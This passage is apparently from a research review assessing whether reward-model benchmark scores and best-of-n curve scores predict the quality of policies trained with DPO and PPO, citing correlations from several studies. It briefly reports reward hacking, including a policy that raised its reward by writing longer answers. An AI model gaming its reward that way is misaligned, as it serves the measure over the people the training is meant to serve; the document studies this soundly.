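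They then used DPO to train nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on preference pairs built from a different reward model's scores. For each of 8,000 prompts, every reward model scored the same 16 responses. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untrained models.

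The nine trained policies had ratings from 1172 to 1216, each with a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Four of them rated slightly below the original model, which scored 1178 before this training.

Frick and colleagues chart the correlation for each metric. One can also calculate it directly from their tables, averaging each score over the four language models that generated the benchmark responses. The sign of the error is reversed here so higher is better in every row.

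| Score | Correlation with rating | 95% interval | Without Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 0.53 | −0.20 to 0.88 | 0.16 |
| End score | 0.45 | −0.30 to 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Squared error | 0.49 | −0.26 to 0.87 | 0.05 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, and they depend almost entirely on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, which had the best value on all three scores and produced the highest-rated policy. Among the other eight reward models, the scores barely predict the ratings.

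Accuracy did better. Frick and colleagues report that their benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and that accuracy on human preference data was the best predictor. With nine reward models, the interval for that correlation is 0.22 to 0.95, which overlaps heavily with the intervals above. The correlation is also the highest among many metrics and types of prompt, so it probably overstates somewhat how well accuracy predicts the ratings.

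The experiment was a weak test of whether the curve scores predict policy quality. DPO trained on responses written by the original model, so training couldn't uncover new kinds of response that exploit the reward model. Frick and colleagues similarly suggest that the three scores may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. The curves also measure correctness, while visitors voted according to their own preferences. And all nine reward models performed well on an existing benchmark, which left less variation for any score to predict.

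Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) later reused the same pools of 32 responses in *Whether or Where?* to measure how often best-of-n curves turn down. They counted a fall only when its 95% interval excluded zero. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, such falls were rare, and all were in code generation. So in the other four areas, the peak and the end score mostly measure the same thing, and neither is of much use for measuring overoptimization.

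Gui and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the average correctness of all responses from that of the responses the reward model ranks highest. When the score was negative on one half of the prompts, they capped n in best-of-n sampling and measured the effect on the other half. The score reliably predicted where a cap would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. They trained no policies, so the result applies only to best-of-n.

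### Tests with reinforcement learning

The closest thing to a test of the fixed-budget gold score under RL is in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Wen and colleagues measured how well various metrics predicted the normalized drop ratio, the gain from optimizing against the proxy as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold model. One metric, Bo5, is a best-of-n score with only five responses. These are its rank correlations with the outcome, along with those of two kinds of accuracy:

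| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bo5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy with two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Bo5 did no better than accuracy measured on the same number of responses. At n = 5 the KL divergence is only 0.81 nats, so Bo5 mostly reflects the initial rise of the curve. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes this a harder test than Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the 90 pairs of proxy and gold models come from ten reward models that differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped.

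Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. Across 113 reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and training it with DPO on the same preference data raised that to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% all brought PPO to about the same level as DPO, so above a certain quality, a better reward model made little difference.

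Some of the top reward models did much worse under PPO when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than the ones used in PPO. Using different base models had the strongest effect, and changing the KL penalty didn't remove it. The best-of-16 results of these reward models remained consistent with their benchmark accuracy. A high fixed-budget gold score therefore doesn't guarantee a good trained policy, even on the same tasks. The other curve scores may share this weakness when they come from best-of-n, because best-of-n only selects from responses the policy can already produce.

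More recent studies have trained policies to test whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality, but they didn't compute any of the four scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, but higher accuracy on RewardBench didn't always lead to a better policy. The paper concludes that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than RewardBench accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, for instance, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. This indirectly supports measuring robustness, though the paper doesn't quantify it.

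*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also included reasoning quality correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset. A curve score would have to compete with this kind of measure, which doesn't require large pools of responses.

The best of three benchmarks in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

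A first comparison of all four scores wouldn't require new training, because anyone with Kim and colleagues' fitted curves could calculate the scores and compare them with the existing PPO results. However, ten reward models would be too few to show which score predicts best. Even with 30, an r² of 0.75 would have an interval of 0.54 to 0.87.
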